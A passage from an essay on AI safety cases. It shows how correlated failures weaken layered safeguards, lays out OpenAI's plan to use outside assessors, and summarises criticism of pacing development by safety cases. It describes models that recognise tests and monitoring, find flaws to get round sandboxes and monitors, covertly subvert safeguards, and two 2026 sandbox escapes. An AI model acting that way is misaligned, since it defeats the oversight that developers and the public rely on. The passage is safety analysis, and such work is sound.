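- a violation rate above 0.2% at any later checkpoint
- a rise in test awareness past a set level
- any period in which the monitor did not record the model's actions

The last condition matters because missing records can look the same as good behaviour.

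### Combining the evidence

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. It argues for several layers of safeguards because if one fails, others can still prevent or limit harm. The extra layers help less if they fail for the same reasons.

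Suppose each safeguard fails to stop 5% of attempted violations. If the failures are independent, all three of three safeguards fail together in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of cases, or one in 8,000. Now suppose that 4% of attempts come from a model capable enough to recognise monitoring and find flaws that engineers missed, and that each safeguard fails against 80% of these. Against the remaining attempts, each fails about 1.9% of the time. Every safeguard still has an overall failure rate of 5%, but the combined rates are very different:

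| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 39 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 61 |

Multiplying the failure rates of three safeguards understates the risk by a factor of more than 160. Adding a fourth safeguard barely reduces the risk, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the capable model.

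Testing each safeguard separately can't distinguish the two situations, because each fails 5% of the time in both. Engineers would have to test them together, for example by taking 100 attempts that got past the monitor and trying them on the sandbox. About 5 should succeed if the failures are independent, and about 52 if they share this cause. The test only works if some of the attempts are as skilful as the ones the engineers fear.

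Several steps in the case for the coding agent share a cause of failure. A model that recognises tests could undermine the trend, the fresh tasks and any monitoring it can detect. The audit and the graders may rely on the same mistaken idea of what counts as a violation. OpenAI also expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the attacker, the monitor and the model in training all belong to one family, they may overlook the same flaws. The proof about the access filter is the most independent evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's goals, although a more capable model is more likely to find a way around the filter.

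The two escapes of 2026 are a very small sample, but they don't look like independent failures with tiny probabilities. In July the sandbox failed and the monitoring then in place did not prevent the break-in. In September the sandbox failed again, but the expanded monitoring worked.

Shared causes of failure make backup safeguards more likely to fail together, but they make it less likely that at least one of an argument's required assumptions is false. If an argument needs five assumptions and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 25%. A developer who doesn't know how the assumptions are related can use that as a safe figure. For backup safeguards, the chance that all of them fail is at most the failure rate of the best one. If each has a 5% chance of failing, that limit is 5% however many there are.

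### Who judges the case

Developers have strong reasons to find their own arguments convincing. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly subvert the company's safeguards. The team will assess whether training encouraged subversion, whether strong tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with access to checkpoints and monitoring records. Transluce will examine the quality of the alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings.

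These assessments could expose some of the shared failures that a developer would miss, because the assessors choose some of their own experiments. But their access is limited. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, republished by Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI says that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time.

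In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that better access would not solve the main problem, which is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would then have to rely on judgement while companies pushed to continue, and safety cases could end up legitimising dangerous work. He also objects that waiting to act until a deployment is dangerous may be too late. OpenAI's proposal partly answers this by requiring a safety case during training, but it would not stop someone from stealing research that makes dangerous models easier to build.

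The case for the coding agent supports Westover's main point to some extent. It is fairly convincing for a model too weak to recognise tests or find unknown software flaws, and much less so for one that can do both. Writing it out still shows which assumption a developer would be relying on, and gives an assessor something specific to challenge. To find out whether reviewers do more than approve every case of this kind, outsiders would need a record of the runs that reviewers refused to let continue, with their reasons. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is only a partial example, since it concerned a release rather than a training run, OpenAI made it internally, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business.
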